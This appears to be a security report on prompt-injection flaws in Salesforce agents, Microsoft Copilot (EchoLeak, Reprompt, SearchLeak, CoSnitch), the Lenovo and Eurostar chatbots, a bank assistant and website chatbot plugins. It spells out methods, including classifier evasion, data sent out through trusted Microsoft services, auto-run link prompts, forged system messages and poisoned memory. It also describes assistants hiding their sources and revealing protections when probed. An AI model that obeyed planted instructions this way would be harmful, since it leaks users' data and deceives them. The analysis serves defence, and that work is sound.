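In April 2026, after ForcedLeak and before SalesBleed, Capsule Security disclosed flaws in Agentforce and in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. Outsiders could use public forms to extract sensitive company data from agents on both platforms, and both vendors released patches, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database.

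The OECD entry describes the flaws as "exploited in practice", but an AI system generated that text, and the phrase probably refers to Capsule's own tests rather than an attack on real companies. The case is therefore best treated as a live demonstration, and the evidence for it is weaker than for ForcedLeak or SalesBleed.

Capsule's findings show that connecting a public form to an agent with access to company data is also dangerous outside Salesforce. They are weaker evidence about Trusted URLs, because it is unclear whether Capsule bypassed that control, found another way to get data out, or tested Agentforce before Salesforce introduced it.

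### False support requests that changed customer records

A list of permitted addresses does not stop an attacker from changing data. Zenity demonstrated this kind of attack on Einstein at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, where it also presented an attack on Copilot Studio agents. The Einstein attack used false support requests, which outsiders can submit through Web-to-Case or Email-to-Case.

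Salesforce had given Einstein an unusual protection. When Einstein looked up records, the surrounding program showed them directly to the employee without passing them to the model. This made the assistant less useful, but it should have kept any instructions planted in the records from reaching the model.

Zenity found that the records still remained in the conversation's context, and that the model read them when the employee asked a follow-up question. A planted instruction could therefore stay inactive until the employee asked a particular question, even several turns later, which is why Zenity called the technique "prompt mines".

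The lookup also passed on only one free-text field from each support request, the subject line, which holds at most 255 characters. The researchers therefore spread their instructions over four requests. The screen showed only the first three records a search returned, so the planted records could reach the model without the employee seeing them.

In the demonstration, an employee asked for the open support requests and then asked what the first one was about. Einstein responded by replacing every customer's contact details with an address the researchers had chosen. Zenity describes the result as corrupted data. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* emphasises that an attacker could reroute customers' correspondence through a server the attacker controls. The company loses the correct addresses, and its later messages to customers go to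 the attacker as normal outgoing mail, so the attack needs no suspicious image or link.

By default, Einstein could not change records. A customer first had to connect Salesforce's ready-made action for updating contacts, which took two clicks. Zenity assumed that a company had done this. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers had found hundreds of installations that automatically turned outside requests into records, but it is unclear how many of them also let Einstein edit contacts. The case is a live demonstration on a configuration that the researchers chose, and there is no public evidence of exploitation.

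Zenity and Salesforce gave conflicting accounts of the fix. Zenity wrote that Salesforce's engineers already knew of the problem, that the company would give no timeline for a fix, and that "the attack still works". According to SecurityWeek, Zenity also claimed that Salesforce had marked the flaw as one it would not fix. Salesforce then told SecurityWeek that it had "fixed the specific issue on July 11, 2025", almost a month before the conference, and that nobody could exploit it any more.

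Zenity and Salesforce could both be right if Zenity last ran the attack before that date, or if Salesforce blocked one version while a variation still worked. Either way, the July fix was narrow, because text from a public form could still steer a Salesforce agent when Noma reported ForcedLeak, 17 days after the date Salesforce gives.

### What customers can control

Salesforce can fix its platform for all customers, but each customer decides which public forms to open and which records an agent can read, as well as what actions the agent can take. In its reply about the Einstein attack, Salesforce directed customers to a help page on using agent actions safely.

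After ForcedLeak, Noma advised customers to enforce Trusted URLs and to search their existing leads for unusual submissions. The search is useful even after a fix, because blocking one route for sending data out doesn't delete malicious instructions already in the database. A lead planted in 2025 might fail for months and then work when someone finds another route.

Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, also passed on advice to validate any field that outsiders can fill in and to scan it for injected instructions. Strict validation works better for a phone number or postcode than for a description box, where a genuine enquirer may write almost anything. Scanning may catch crude attempts, but adaptive attacks defeated most of the 12 published defences in 2025, which is a reason not to depend on it.

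The list of approved addresses also needs maintenance. Approving a domain means relying on its owner to keep it registered and to control what the server does. Salesforce failed to do this with one of its own domains, and a customer who approves the sites of a dozen suppliers is relying on all of them. Removing old entries takes little work and reduces that risk.

Limiting what the agent can read would help even when the address check fails. If the agent had been able to read only the enquiry it was processing, the planted text in ForcedLeak and SalesBleed could have made it send the attacker little more than the attacker's own words. This limit would be less convenient for salespeople, who may want to know whether the enquirer's company is already a customer. An ordinary program could look that up and show the result to the salesperson without giving it to the model.

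Changes to records need a different safeguard, because Einstein altered the contacts in Zenity's demonstration before the employee could stop it. By default, Salesforce now makes agents ask for confirmation before risky actions in Slack, and companies could require the same before an agent edits customer records. An employee who had only asked what a support request was about would have good reason to refuse if the agent proposed changing every customer's email address.

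## Email and files in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, takes in strangers' text through email, which nearly every office worker has, whereas Salesforce's agents took it in through web forms. Between June 2025 and August 2026, researchers published four ways of getting private data out of Copilot. Aim Labs found the first, EchoLeak, and the data security firm Varonis found Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. All four were live demonstrations, and there is no public evidence that criminals used any of them.

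The name Copilot covers more than one product. EchoLeak and SearchLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, which works with an organisation's mail and files. Reprompt and CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, a free chat assistant for consumers.

### What Copilot can read for an employee

Employees use Microsoft 365 Copilot inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs. When someone asks a question, Copilot searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects an organisation's data. Aim Labs reports that the search covers the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. Copilot adds the passages it finds to the model's context, and the model uses them to write its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

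Copilot can fetch only what the employee has permission to open, which keeps a junior clerk from using it to read the directors' files. But this check doesn't depend on who wrote the text. Employees have permission to read the emails they receive, so a stranger's email passes the check. If an employee asks about parental leave, Copilot may fetch both the personnel department's policy and an outsider's email that mentions leave. The outsider's text then enters Copilot's context, even though the outsider can't log in to Copilot.

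The attack works only if Copilot retrieves the attacker's email. Aim Labs wrote one long message that touched on many everyday office subjects, so that some part of it would match a wide range of questions. The victim had to use Copilot but did not have to open the message or click anything. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, gave a slightly different account in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), in which Copilot scans mail in the background. Aim Labs' technical report, which is the better guide, describes Copilot retrieving mail in response to a question.

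### How EchoLeak got past the safeguards

Aim Labs, the research team of the startup Aim Security, spent about three months learning how Copilot worked and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. The fullest academic treatment is *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It analyses Aim Labs' published research and credits the team with the discovery. Its subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a real product, not that it had victims.

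Microsoft already ran incoming text through a classifier, a separate program trained to recognise prompt injection and keep it away from the model. Aim Labs got past it by wording the email's instructions as though they were for the human recipient.

Microsoft also removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, because clicking one can send data out. The filter caught links written in the usual format but missed another format that the chat window also accepted. If these had been the only two failures, EchoLeak would have worked only when the user clicked a link.

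Next, the researchers used an image instead of a link so that the victim did not have to click. The filter had the same gap for images. The remaining control was a list of permitted image addresses, like the one that failed in ForcedLeak. The researchers' server was not on the list, but many Microsoft services were. One of them, part of SharePoint, would fetch content from any address it received, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim Labs then found a Teams service that did the same without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the list allowed, and Teams passed the request, including the private data, to the researchers' server.

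Unlike Salesforce, Microsoft still controlled the trusted address, but trusting it meant trusting every function that ran there, including one that forwarded requests to third parties.

Copilot normally cites the sources for its answers, which might have led an employee to the suspicious email, but the planted text made Copilot omit that email from its citations. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have noticed at most a broken link or image.

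The data at risk was everything in Copilot's context at the time, including the chat so far and the documents Copilot had fetched. That data would therefore have been much more sensitive if an employee was asking about a planned takeover than if they were asking about the canteen.

Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation makes the model use internal data without the user's consent. Copilot was in effect a confused deputy, and Willison doubted that the pattern was new or needed its own name. Aim Labs' claim to a "first" is narrower than some headlines suggest, since leaking data through an assistant's answers was an established technique. EchoLeak was new because the victim never had to direct the assistant to the hostile text.

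### The repair of EchoLeak

Gruss told Fortune that Microsoft tried a first fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished the patch in May, and both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Goldman's figure of five months therefore includes the time until publication; the repair took about four. Gruss thought this was very slow and attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the flaw and the time it took to involve the right teams at Microsoft.

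Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral describe one change that strips the overlooked kinds of links and images from incoming external content. They also say Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep external communications out of Copilot in some situations. Keeping them out protects more thoroughly, because an email that never enters the context can't steer Copilot, but Copilot then can't summarise a customer's complaint or compare two suppliers' offers.

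Aim Security has given two answers on whether customers could have protected themselves earlier. According to its technical report, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, as far as Aim knows. *EchoLeak*, Aim's Q&A page, attributes the exposure to Copilot's default configuration and mentions that organisations can make Copilot ignore external email. Both could be true if the setting became available with the fix, as Reddy and Gujral's account suggests. Either way, companies that kept the default settings were exposed.

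### Injection classifiers as a defence

A classifier like Microsoft's can screen text from any source without changes to the assistant. But office workers routinely email each other requests to collect figures, forward files and keep things confidential, and the wording doesn't show whether a person or a program will act on them. Aim Labs' email, for example, never mentioned AI. Aim Labs also points out that good collections of real attacks are scarce, so developers have little data for training a classifier.

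The odds also favour the attacker, who can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier catches 95 percent of hostile emails, and an attacker sends 20 that differ enough for each to have an independent chance of getting through. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Developers could make the classifier stricter, but any filter that judges wording will block more legitimate mail if it is tuned to catch more attacks. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of messages, a company receiving 50,000 a day would have 500 missing from Copilot's answers.

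Microsoft used other barriers besides the classifier, but an attacker with access to the same product can study each barrier separately, as Aim Labs did, and send the email only after finding a way around all of them. If four barriers each stopped nine attempts in ten and failed independently, only one attempt in 10,000 would pass them all. That calculation works for accidents, but not for an attacker who can prepare in this way.

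Aim Labs suggests that a guard could look for external text that refers to data outside itself, such as a stranger's email asking for something from the user's other documents, rather than for prompt injection in general. It compares this to software security, where naming one specific kind of memory error helped engineers build a defence against it. The idea is sensible, and close to the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text. However, a guard would still have to interpret language to recognise such a reference. Aim sells a product based on this approach, and its report gives no detection rates.

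Reddy and Gujral also recommend better filters, along with stricter separation of external text and control over where data may go. Classifiers are worth having because they can stop careless attacks and alert a security team, but a classifier alone doesn't justify letting an assistant read strangers' mail alongside confidential files.

### Links that submit a question

The three flaws Varonis found begin with a link instead of an email. Many AI services let a link include a question, which appears in the chat box when someone opens the link. If the service also submits the question automatically, whoever wrote the link can give the assistant instructions in the victim's logged-in session. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft site, so checking the domain before clicking doesn't help.

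This attack falls between direct and indirect injection. The attacker has no access to the chat, but the instructions arrive as the user's own message rather than in a document the assistant reads. Even a model that perfectly followed its ranking of instructions would obey them, because it is supposed to do what the user asks. The fix has to come from the surrounding program, which can refuse to run a question until the user has seen and confirmed it.

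### Reprompt

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal and states that Microsoft 365 Copilot customers were not affected. After the user clicked once, the attacker could ask for the user's name and location, their holiday plans, the subject of their last conversation, or a summary of the files they had opened that day. The attack required no plugins or connected accounts.

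The data left in the addresses of web pages that Copilot fetched. Microsoft had safeguards here too: Copilot normally needed a good reason to fetch an address, and it could remove sensitive data from the address. Varonis found that this removal applied only to the first request. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but sent it in the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to keep the product fast.

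The researchers' server could then reply with new instructions based on the data it had just received, and the exchange continued even if the victim closed the Copilot tab. The original link would not have shown what was taken, because the server sent the requests for the most sensitive data later.

Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft had fixed the flaw by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot vulnerability allowed attackers to quietly steal your personal data*. Windows Central contrasts Reprompt with EchoLeak because Reprompt needed only one click and no further input. EchoLeak needed no click, but the attack didn't work until the victim asked Copilot something.

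### SearchLeak

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) showed that a similar link worked against the enterprise search in the business version of Copilot, which looks through a company's mail, meetings and files. The search treated the text in the link as instructions as well as search terms. Varonis had seen this weakness in the consumer product and was surprised to find it in the business version, which supposedly had stronger protection.

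The attacker could access whatever the user who clicked could access, including email, calendar entries, meeting notes, and SharePoint and OneDrive files. The published demonstration extracted the title of an email. Email titles sometimes contain one-time login codes, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that these codes often stay valid for several minutes.

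Two ordinary web flaws let the data out. Microsoft converted Copilot's answer into harmless plain text only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it and requested the image before this protection took effect. The list of permitted image addresses should have stopped the request, but it included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which can fetch an image from any address a visitor supplies. Bing forwarded the data, as Teams had in EchoLeak.

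Microsoft had some warning of this. Aim Labs published the full list of permitted addresses in its 2025 report, and Bing was on it. The EchoLeak case had also shown that attackers can use a trusted service to send data out if it fetches addresses on request. It is unclear whether Microsoft then checked the other services on the list, but a thorough check should have found Bing's image search.

Microsoft disclosed the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and said it was already fixed. Varonis published the details on 15 June but did not say when it had reported the flaw to Microsoft, so the time Microsoft took to fix it is unknown.

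SearchLeak is easily confused with EchoLeak. Both affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, both sent data out through a trusted Microsoft service, and Microsoft titled both "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". The zero-click label and the score of 9.3 belong to EchoLeak, and accounts that apply either to SearchLeak have mixed them up. The Next Web distinguishes them but counts EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak as "three disclosures in six months", although the first and last were a year apart.

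### CoSnitch

The third one-click flaw, CVE-2026-24301, was again in Copilot Personal. By the time Varonis did the research for *CoSnitch* (2026), a link could fill in a question, but the user still had to press Enter. The researchers asked Copilot why a question couldn't run by itself. Copilot kept explaining, and in one refusal it described an undocumented setting that had once made questions run automatically, along with the protections that supposedly disabled it. The researchers tried the setting, and it worked.

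Microsoft may have added the requirement to press Enter when it fixed Reprompt. If so, CoSnitch bypassed that fix, though Varonis does not say this and the two fixes overlapped in time.

CoSnitch was more serious than Reprompt because people can connect Copilot Personal to outside accounts. The attacker could reach the user's past chats, Copilot's memory of the user, and any connected Gmail, Google Drive, calendar or OneDrive account. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email that contained a password. As in Reprompt, Copilot sent data out by fetching a web address, so no image had to load in the victim's browser.

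Varonis also reported a weakness that did not depend on the link. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a hostile web page, hidden text on the page could add the attacker's instructions to Copilot's memory and influence later conversations. The instructions stayed there until the user deleted them, even if the user changed their password. Anyone who had Copilot summarise such a page before the fix might still have the instructions in memory, so the memory settings are worth checking.

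Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the fix about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. This was the longest known repair of the four, although Microsoft runs the service and can change it without customers installing anything.

Varonis is partly to blame for the belief that CoSnitch affected the business product. Its report places the flaw in Copilot Personal but also claims that it takes data "from enterprises" and discusses "enterprise users" who connect their accounts. Microsoft's record of the flaw lists only Copilot Web as affected. *The AI That Ratted Itself Out*, a page from the United Nations University (UNU), explicitly states that Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected. Companies still had some reason to care, because employees use consumer assistants for work, with or without permission. In *Copilot Exposed Its Own Vulnerabilities When Prompted*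 (Alger, 2026), Lior Adar, who did the research, advised organisations to find out which AI tools their staff actually use. UNU's advice to update or reinstall Copilot is unnecessary because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers.

### Why the severity scores differ

Microsoft rates the severity of flaws in its own products when it assigns a CVE. The US National Vulnerability Database, run by the standards institute NIST, may then add its own score. The two scores differ for both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, and the ratings that make up each score show where the differences come from.

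| Flaw and scorer | Victim must act | Harm crosses a security boundary | Secrecy of data | Integrity of data | Availability | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft | No | Yes | High | Low | None | 9.3 |
| EchoLeak, US database | No | No | High | None | None | 7.5 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft | Yes | No | High | None | None | 6.5 |
| SearchLeak, US database | No | No | High | None | None | 7.5 |
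| CoSnitch, Microsoft | Yes | No | High | High | High | 8.8 |

The last three columns of ratings describe how badly an attack could harm each property. CVSS version 3.1 combines them into an impact figure, and combines the ratings for ease of attack into a second figure. If the harm stays within one security boundary, the score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) records both assessments of EchoLeak. The US database added 3.9 for ease of attack to 3.6 for impact and got 7.5. Microsoft thought that the harm crossed a boundary and that an attacker could also alter some data, which raised the impact to 4.7. The formula multiplies the sum by 1.08 when a boundary is crossed, so Microsoft's score was 9.3. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) correctly gives both scores,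 and quoting only one would hide a real disagreement.

The SearchLeak scores differ because Microsoft counted the victim's click and NIST's database did not. Counting the click lowers the ease-of-attack score to about 2.8 and the total from 7.5 to 6.5. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 06/09/2026* (2026) gives "User Interaction not identified" as the reason for its different rating, both here and for seven other Microsoft flaws. Microsoft's one-sentence public description did not mention a click. The database added its score on 8 June, according to the change history in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a page on the tracking site CVEfeed, and Varonis explained the attack a week later. Microsoft's rating is therefore better on this point, though the database's score reflects what its analyst could know at the time.

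Two news reports got the flaw's severity scores wrong. The Next Web denied that the US database had given it 7.5, perhaps because the database displays Microsoft's score beside its own. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported that Microsoft had rated the flaw "10/10 critical". Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives SearchLeak a numerical score of 6.5 and rates it critical on a separate scale that uses words. Varonis had written of a "max severity rating of critical", which a reader could easily mistake for a score of ten.

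Microsoft's ratings are also inconsistent. In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, an outsider made Copilot fetch an organisation's private data and send it away, but Microsoft rated only EchoLeak as crossing a security boundary. If SearchLeak had received the same boundary and integrity ratings as EchoLeak, it would have scored 8.2, even though it requires a click.

CoSnitch, a flaw in a free consumer product, has a higher official score than SearchLeak, which exposed company files. This can happen because CVSS doesn't measure how valuable the data is. The high integrity rating makes sense if Microsoft was thinking of the planted memories. The high availability rating is harder to understand, because Varonis describes nothing that would put Copilot out of service. Without that rating, the score would be 8.1. OpenCVE's *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) still showed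 the US database's analysis as pending in September 2026, so there was no second assessment to compare.

These scores can help a company decide which software to update first, but here Microsoft had already fixed the flaws. A more useful way to compare the four flaws is by whether the victim had to click and what the assistant could access.

### What "no evidence of exploitation" leaves open

Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed EchoLeak before customers "were impacted", and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation of the flaw as "none". Microsoft's records for SearchLeak and CoSnitch have "No" under exploitation, and Varonis also saw no sign that anyone had used CoSnitch. These statements are not fully independent. Aim cites Microsoft for its assurance that EchoLeak affected no customers, and CISA made its entry on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public.

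Microsoft's word is useful evidence because it runs the servers. EchoLeak and SearchLeak sent data through Teams and Bing, so an attack should have left unusual requests in Microsoft's own logs. But its public records don't show which logs it searched or how far back. A search of the last month could miss earlier attacks on a flaw that had been open for a year, and nobody has published how long any of the four flaws existed before researchers noticed it.

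Victims were unlikely to report anything. In EchoLeak, Copilot hid the email that had influenced its answer. In CoSnitch, according to Varonis, the outgoing request looked like any other page request from Copilot. A company might therefore have learned of a leak only when someone used the data.

Microsoft's record for CoSnitch credits researchers Adar and Spandan Pokhrel, and Anshuman Goel of Microsoft, on separate lines, which suggests that they found the flaw independently. If so, it was not especially hard to find, and a criminal could also have found it during the eight months before the repair, though this is not evidence of an attack.

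Automated trackers can also overstate the risk. CVEfeed reports a public exploit for SearchLeak, but the item it lists is a Chinese archive of technology newsletters. GCVE's record for EchoLeak includes a computer-generated estimate, dated November 2026, of a 7 percent chance that exploitation will be observed within 30 days. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its servers about 18 months earlier, and customers have no old copies of the service left to attack.

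## The Lenovo and Eurostar website chatbots

Chatbots on public websites usually have much less access than Copilot, which can search an employee's mail and files, but they can still put people at risk if the website treats their answers as trusted code. In 2025 researchers tested the support chatbots of Lenovo, the computer maker, and Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and mainland Europe. Both sites displayed the model's answers as part of the web page without enough checking. At Lenovo this exposed the login sessions of support staff, while at Eurostar the researchers did not show harm to anyone else. The researchers demonstrated both flaws on the live sites, and there is no public evidence that criminals used either one.

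### How a chatbot's answer can run as code

Web pages use HTML, a language in which tags among the text make the browser show a link, load an image or run a program. If a website inserts a chatbot's answer into the page unchanged, the browser follows any tags in it as though the site's developers had written them. This flaw, called cross-site scripting (XSS), was familiar long before chatbots.

The standard defence is to convert the characters that mark a tag into harmless equivalents, so that the visitor sees the tag as text. A site that needs links or bold type can allow a short list of safe tags and delete all others. Developers routinely do this with comments and other text that visitors submit. A chatbot's answer seems to come from the company's own system, so developers can easily forget that a visitor can dictate much of it.

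### Lenovo's Lena and the support agent's session

Lena, the customer-support chatbot on Lenovo's website, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 when the news site Cybernews tested it. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an attack that needed a single 400-character message. The message combined an ordinary question about a laptop with instructions for formatting the answer. Lena's reply contained code that made the browser send its session cookies to the researchers' server.

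A session cookie is data that a website gives a browser after someone logs in. The browser sends it back with every request, so the user doesn't have to enter a password on each page. Anyone who copies the cookie can usually use the account until the session ends. Two-factor authentication, which protected Instagram users from Meta's assistant, often doesn't stop this because the real user has already completed the login.

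At first the code ran only in the browser of the person who had typed the message. But Lenovo's server saved Lena's answer in the conversation history. If the customer then asked for a human, a support agent would open the conversation as a routine part of the job. Opening it was enough to make the agent's browser run the saved code and send out the agent's cookies as well.

This was direct injection, but the main victim was an employee who read the conversation later. The model had no cookies to reveal. It wrote the code, and the employee's browser supplied the cookies, so restricting what Lena could look up would not have prevented the theft. Some headlines were misleading on this point. Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*, wrote that Lena could be tricked into providing sensitive company data.

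An attacker with a stolen agent session could have logged in to Lenovo's support platform and read other customers' active chats, and possibly past ones. Cybernews also listed what other code might do in the agent's browser, such as recording keystrokes, changing what the agent saw or opening a fake login page, all of which are plausible for XSS. The researchers further suggested that an attacker might run system commands and move on to other computers in Lenovo's network, but they did not attempt this. Browsers normally stop web pages from running system commands, so that step would probably have needed another flaw.

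It is less clear whether the researchers used the agents' cookies. TechRadar's *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot could be turned into a secret hacker* reports that they obtained cookies from human agents, "essentially taking over their accounts". Cybernews writes that a transfer to a real agent yields that agent's cookies, but describes logging in with them only as a possibility. The safest reading is that the researchers captured the cookies but did not use them.

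Lenovo confirmed the XSS flaw, thanked the researchers and told Cybernews that it had "promptly assessed the risk and implemented corrective actions". Adversa AI's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Incident* (2025) dates the discovery to 22 July and the patch to August. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an AI incident database entry dated 18 August, lists the flaw as already patched, so Lenovo fixed it less than four weeks after its discovery.

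Lenovo did not explain what it had changed. It may have encoded Lena's answers, blocked the agents' browsers from contacting unknown servers, or both. Websites can also mark session cookies so that code in a page can't read them. Lenovo had apparently not done this, since the researchers received the cookies. Encoding is the most complete of these fixes because it stops the code from running at all. In its statement, Lenovo also did not tell customers whether it had searched old conversations for similar messages. That search would have been worthwhile because code in a saved conversation could have run again each time someone opened it.

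### What Eurostar's chatbot failed to check

Ross Donald of the security testing firm Pen Test Partners came across Eurostar's chatbot while planning a trip. Eurostar had published a vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders look for flaws within set limits. Donald noticed that the chatbot refused every off-topic question in the same words. A model usually varies its wording, so he suspected a separate program was screening the messages.

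Donald (2025) explains in *Eurostar AI vulnerability* how the screening worked. With every new message, the customer's browser sent Eurostar the whole chat history, which the model needed as context. A guard program on Eurostar's server checked the newest message. If it passed, the server added a signature, a code that would later show whether anyone had altered the message.

The server then verified the signature only on the latest message. Users can change anything their browser sends, so Donald could rewrite an earlier message and leave the latest one harmless or even empty. The guard approved the latest message, and the model received it along with the altered history. Donald used this to get the chatbot to reveal its model's name and its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions.

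Those instructions told the model to write its answers in HTML so that it could link to Eurostar's help pages, and the site displayed the HTML without sanitizing it. Donald got the chatbot to produce harmless code, which ran in his own browser.

The fourth flaw was that Eurostar's server did not check whether it had issued the identifiers it received. Eurostar gave each conversation and message a long random identifier, which is hard to guess and so helps keep customers' chats separate. But the server continued a chat after Donald changed its identifier to "hello". He suspected that an attacker could plant code in a conversation and then get the site to load that conversation for someone else. He did not test this, because trying to reach other people's chats would have broken the programme's rules.

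### How serious the Eurostar flaws were

Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot was an experimental service with no access to other systems. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* quotes a spokesperson saying "no sensitive customer data was at risk" because a customer login protected all data.

Donald's findings support the first part of that defence. He wrote that the injection exposed no other user's data and that the issues "weren't desperately serious", given how little the chatbot could do. Getting past the guard only let him steer a model that could answer questions about trains. The system prompt is not much of a secret, and some AI companies publish theirs. Many bug bounty programmes refuse to pay for reports of code that runs only in the attacker's own browser because the problem is so minor.

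The argument about the login is weaker. XSS is dangerous because the code runs in the browser of someone who may already be logged in. Lena, for example, needed no access to the support platform to expose the agents who used it. If Donald was right about the conversation identifiers, or if Eurostar's staff opened customers' chats in a similar window, the code could have reached another person, but nobody has shown that either route was possible. On the public evidence, Eurostar was probably right that customer data was safe, although City AM's headline suggests otherwise.

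Lenovo and Eurostar made the same mistake in displaying answers, but the incidents differed in severity because of who else could open the conversation. A company can check who has that access without knowing anything about language models. Transcripts may appear on a support agent's screen, in a manager's quality review or in a customer's chat history, and each of these places has to display the text safely.

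### The quarrel over disclosure

Pen Test Partners emailed its report to the address in Eurostar's disclosure programme on 11 June 2025 and wrote again a week later, but got no answer to either message. On 7 July Donald's colleague Ken Munro used LinkedIn to contact Eurostar's head of security, who replied on 16 July that the researchers should use the disclosure programme. When they asked again on 31 July, Eurostar said it had no record of their report.

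In the meantime, Eurostar had handed the programme to an outside company and replaced the old email address with a form on a new page. Pen Test Partners declined to resubmit the report, and Eurostar eventually found the original email.

At some point in these exchanges, a Eurostar security executive suggested that further attempts to draw attention to the flaws could be seen as blackmail, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). Donald replied in his report that blackmail requires a threat and that there had been none. Pen Test Partners sells security testing and benefits from publicity, but its published timeline supports Donald. The firm used the official address first, then wrote privately, and published only on 22 December, after Eurostar had made repairs.

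Eurostar told City AM that it encourages responsible disclosure and that any issues found in early testing were "addressed promptly". Seven weeks after the first email, it had told the researchers that no report existed. Its statement to City AM could still be true if the security team was fixing the chatbot without telling the researchers, which Donald accepts is possible.

It is also unclear whether Eurostar repaired everything. Willing (2025) reports in *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing. Donald also writes in his summary that Eurostar eventually fixed the flaws, but further on he writes that the firm doesn't know whether Eurostar "fully fixed every issue". Other reports sent to the old address may have gone missing. Companies depend on such reports for most of what they learn about these attacks, so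 a company that changes its reporting channel should keep forwarding mail from the old one.

### The same fault in a bank's assistant

Donald warned that Eurostar's flaws would matter more if the chatbot gained access to personal data. In *Banking AI XSS* (2026), the security firm Positive Security describes testing its own business bank's new chatbot, which could already read customer data and start actions such as adding a payee. The chatbot also rendered its answers as web code, and the researchers got harmless code to run on the bank's website within two minutes.

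The researchers then had the code make requests to the bank from inside the logged-in session. In the test, the code fetched only the user's email address and sent it to an outside server. They judged that only multi-factor authentication still prevented them from emptying the account. The attack did not require stealing the session cookie, so hiding the cookie from page code would not have stopped it.

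The bank first classed the flaw as affecting only the person typing, as at Eurostar. The researchers had already shown that an attacker could reach other users by hiding instructions in an invoice. When a customer uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee, the code ran in the customer's session. They also tried payment references, but that demonstration is weaker evidence because the customer's own question repeated some of the instructions.

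Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026, and the bank fixed it two days later, within three hours of acknowledging the report. The speed suggests that this part of the problem is easy to fix. Afterwards the bank's site seemed to encode every answer, a defence that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Filters that looked for hostile input had blocked some of the researchers' attempts, but the researchers found ways around them.

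Willing mentions another case of unsafe display, in a chatbot from Yellow.ai, a supplier of customer service software, which has since patched it.

### Chatbot plugins on 10,417 websites

Lenovo and Eurostar are large companies with security staff, but many smaller businesses buy a chatbot as a plugin, a ready-made component that connects their website to a commercial language model. Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 17 of these plugins. Seven were for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and ten worked on any site.

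The researchers searched an August 2024 archive of the public web for traces of these plugins and found them on 10,417 websites, including those of local governments, universities and airports. By April 2025 the number was 17,474. In a check of 200 sites, only 125 chatbots answered questions. The others had often run out of credit with the model's provider or been switched off by the site's owner. The site counts are therefore best read as a measure of installations.

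Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 of the 2024 sites, had a more basic version of Eurostar's flaw. The visitor's browser sent the conversation history and the plugin did not check it at all, so a visitor could invent earlier messages and choose who appeared to have written them. All eight accepted forged assistant messages, and seven accepted forged system messages, which models give the highest priority.

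The team tested this on 300 randomly chosen live websites that used the most popular plugin, asking each chatbot for its system prompt. A plain request worked on 1 percent of the sites, a request with a forged system message on 56 percent, and one with a forged assistant message on 55 percent. With all methods combined, the team obtained the prompts of 219 chatbots. Unlike most live demonstrations, this one involved other people's websites. The researchers included their contact details and a way to opt out, and they changed nothing on the sites except to add log entries.

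Three quarters of the prompts were slight variations on public templates, so leaking them did little harm. Some live chatbots also disclosed email addresses and past customer service conversations. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to owners giving their chatbots unfiltered company data, a mistake that can expose customers even if nobody forges anything.

### What separating the roles achieved

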